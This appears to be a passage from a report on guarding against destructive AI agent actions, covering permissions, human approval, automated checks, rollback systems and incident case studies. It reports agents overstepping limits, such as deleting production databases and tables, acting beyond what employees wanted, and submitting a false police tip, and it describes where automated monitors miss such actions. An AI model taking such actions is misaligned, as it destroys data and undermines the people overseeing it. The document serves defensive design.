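The engineer could also tell the agent, "Never delete a production database." This would not protect `orders-test-2`, because the agent has mistaken it for a test database. Even a rule that clearly applies, such as the code freeze in the Replit case, makes a forbidden command less likely but can't block it.

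Suppose an instruction reduces the chance of a forbidden deletion to 1 in 1,000 per task. Over 1,000 independent tasks, the chance of at least one such deletion is still 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. If the agent's credential lacks permission to delete databases, the provider will reject every attempt made with that credential.

Instructions can cover cases that software limits can't. "Don't delete anything a colleague may still need" applies to old experiments, archives and situations nobody foresaw, but no permission setting can express it. A company therefore needs software limits for the few outcomes it can't accept and instructions for matters of judgement.

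### When human approval works

Many engineers would approve this deletion if the approval prompt showed only a command containing the name `orders-test-2`. Few would approve it if the prompt also showed that the database holds 2.1 million orders and that the shop added the latest one four seconds ago. Approval works best when the person gets evidence from a source other than the agent and enough time to read it.

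Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands are safe. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work. Users may review plans more closely because each one covers a whole piece of work, but they may also reject a safe plan because they want a different design.

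An experiment provides better evidence of inattention. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had less to lose than engineers working on their own company's systems, so the rejection rate in real work may be higher than 13.6%.

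When Anthropic ran the same commands through its automated check, a model that blocks risky actions, the check stopped 937 of them (89%). The testers caught only six that the check missed, so using both would have stopped 943. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default.

The check does less well on real mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the check missed 17% of 52 cases in which Claude had gone beyond what employees wanted. The check reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not tool results. This protects it from hostile text in those results, but it also can't tell whether the agent got an identifier from a query or made it up.

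In one example, a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name. The check should block this. It might also stop the deletion of `orders-test-2`, because the engineer never named that database, but it would not detect that the shop was using it.

Frequent permission prompts also lead people to turn them off. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions start with the prompts disabled. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers on one team who had turned off approvals because the prompts interrupted their work. Two of their agents then deleted tables from production systems. The tables were temporary and the developers intended to rebuild them, so no harm followed, but nothing would have stopped the agents from deleting important ones.

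Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. If a company requires approval only for these changes, its engineers can give each one more attention. Approving 300 agent requests a day at ten seconds each takes 50 minutes. If only three deletions need approval, an engineer can spend two minutes on each and finish in six minutes.

### Research on undoing an agent's changes

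*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of agents that repairs faults in cloud services and automatically undoes repairs that make the situation worse. Before a repair, the system records the current state and calculates a severity score, a weighted sum of active alerts, broken service guarantees and unhealthy machines. One agent then runs up to 20 commands. If the score has risen afterwards, the system reverses the changes, starting with the most recent. Otherwise, it keeps them.

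In one example, a faulty update raises the score from 15 to 30, and the system restores the original state, which returns the score to 15. The system accepts only actions it can reverse. It refuses other destructive commands or replaces them, for instance by moving a file to backup storage instead of deleting it.

Chen and colleagues tested the undo feature on 13 faults in a simulated cloud, using GPT-4o:

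| Version | Faults repaired | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds | $0.16 |
| Repeated attempts without undo | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| Repeated attempts with undo | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds | $0.88 |

Retrying helped little unless the system first undid the effects of the failed attempt. Thirteen faults is a small sample, and the results on a second set of tests are less convincing. The system repaired 9 of 18 faults there, but in eight problems it took advantage of artificial faults that disappeared after a restart. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that restarting might not work on real faults.

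The severity score would also miss some harmful changes. Deleting a rarely used archive, for example, triggers no alert, so the score would not rise and the system would keep the change. The system's ban on irreversible commands should prevent such a deletion, but Chen and colleagues say their rules may not recognise every destructive command. Customers can also notice errors during a failed repair, even if the system later reverses it.

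Another approach is to delay an agent's actions that affect outside systems, so that there is less to undo. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites research in which holding such actions until a check approved them reduced irreversible mistakes. *Cordon* (2026) holds back all of a task's outside effects until the system has checked the task as a whole. This suits emails and payments better than infrastructure, where an agent often has to create a server before configuring it.

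Such tools are still uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works included a way to roll back changes, and very few of those covered effects outside the agent's own system. *NaSh* (2025) proposes that every API response include the terms for undoing the request, such as a deadline. A program could then require approval for any request that can't be undone, but only if it knew the terms before sending the request.

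### Damage that no rollback reverses

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) defines an action as irreversible if the program running the agent can't restore the earlier state by itself. Examples include sending an email and deleting a file from storage that the program doesn't control. The PocketOS deletion also meets this definition, even though the data was recovered, because the recovery depended on Railway.

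A leaked secret is irreversible in a stricter sense, because deleting it doesn't remove copies that other people have made. If the agent attaches the settings of `orders-test-2`, including its password, to a public bug report, the company has to replace the password, update every program that uses it and check the access logs for unauthorized access. A new password won't recover any orders that somebody has already downloaded. The useful measures are those that prevent the leak, such as keeping secrets where the agent can't read them and limiting where it can send data.

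Losing a secret is easier to repair than leaking one. In an example from *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), a user asks an agent to tidy a folder, and the agent deletes an old file that contains the only copy of the production credentials. A backup would restore them, or an administrator could issue new ones.

### Guidance from governments and cloud providers

On 1 May 2026, six cyber-security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026; announced in CISA, 2026). It recommends most of the barriers described above, including minimal permissions, credentials that expire when the job is done, isolation, limits enforced at the API and human approval before an agent deletes critical records. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide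 when the agent needs approval.

The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. The document contains dozens of recommendations but no measurements that would help a small company decide which to adopt first. One recommendation is to have agents check each other's outputs, but this helps less if all the agents rely on the same outdated label.

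AWS advises companies not to rely on a model's stated confidence, and to search their logs for references to resources that don't exist. That search would find an invented database name but not a mistake about `orders-test-2`, which does exist. Abdelwahab describes Railway's approach as making destructive actions slow and recovery fast.

### Matching measures to the incidents

For most of the incidents, an inexpensive check or a narrower permission would have been enough:

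| Incident | First measure that would have stopped it | Measure that limited the loss, or would have |
|---|---|---|
| Invented `react-codeshift` command | Looking up the package before publishing the instructions | Running installations without access to secrets |
| Gemini CLI and Gupta's files | Listing the desktop after creating the folder | Copying the files before moving them |
| Replit and SaaStr | Separate databases for development and production | Replit's rollback, which worked |
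| DataTalks.Club | Comparing the identifiers in the state file with those of the duplicates | A backup that Terraform could not delete |
| PocketOS | Looking up the volume's environment before deleting it | Soft delete for API requests |
| Anthropic's security tests | A network that reached only the test machines | Live monitoring of the commands, without the model's reasoning |
| False homicide tip | A rule against submitting forms | The police's spam filter, which worked |
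| Meta's exposed data | Probably a preview of who would gain access | Access that expires automatically |
| Amazon's outdated wiki page | Probably a check of the live system | Making the change on a few machines first |
| Kiro and AWS Cost Explorer | A role without permission to delete the environment | A second environment ready to take over |

The entries for Meta and for Amazon's wiki page are the least certain, because neither company has published what its employee changed. The checks also have to be compulsory: the PocketOS agent could have looked up the volume but didn't, so the program would have had to reject any deletion without a lookup.

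A company would not know in advance which of these measures it would need, so it would have to maintain several. They seem to take little work partly because the failures are now known.

### What the measures cost

Some measures interfere little with an agent's useful work. In the tests by Kaya and colleagues, restricted logins lowered the success rate on ordinary tasks by at most nine percentage points, and the drop may have been due to chance. On three systems, the models did so badly even with full rights that the tests could not have shown a drop. The restricted logins also blocked legitimate changes to the database's structure, so an engineer would have to make those changes or temporarily give the agent broader access.

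These measures often take more work to maintain than to set up. Anthropic describes isolated environments as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Rules based on labels work only if the labels are kept accurate, and backups need regular test restorations. Separate accounts add permissions to manage.

Automated checks sometimes block safe work. Anthropic's check wrongly stopped 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. The agent can usually try another approach, so a false alarm disrupts work less than stopping to wait for a person. With soft delete, deleted data still takes up storage, so the company may keep paying for it and can't free the space immediately when a disk is full.

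For rare and dangerous tasks, the company may lose little by not using an agent. An engineer could find out which programs use `orders-test` and delete it by hand in perhaps ten minutes. If this comes up twice a year, automating it would save only 20 minutes, which hardly justifies giving an agent permission to delete databases. An agent that creates and deletes hundreds of temporary databases a day saves far more time, and the company can give it an account that contains only those databases.
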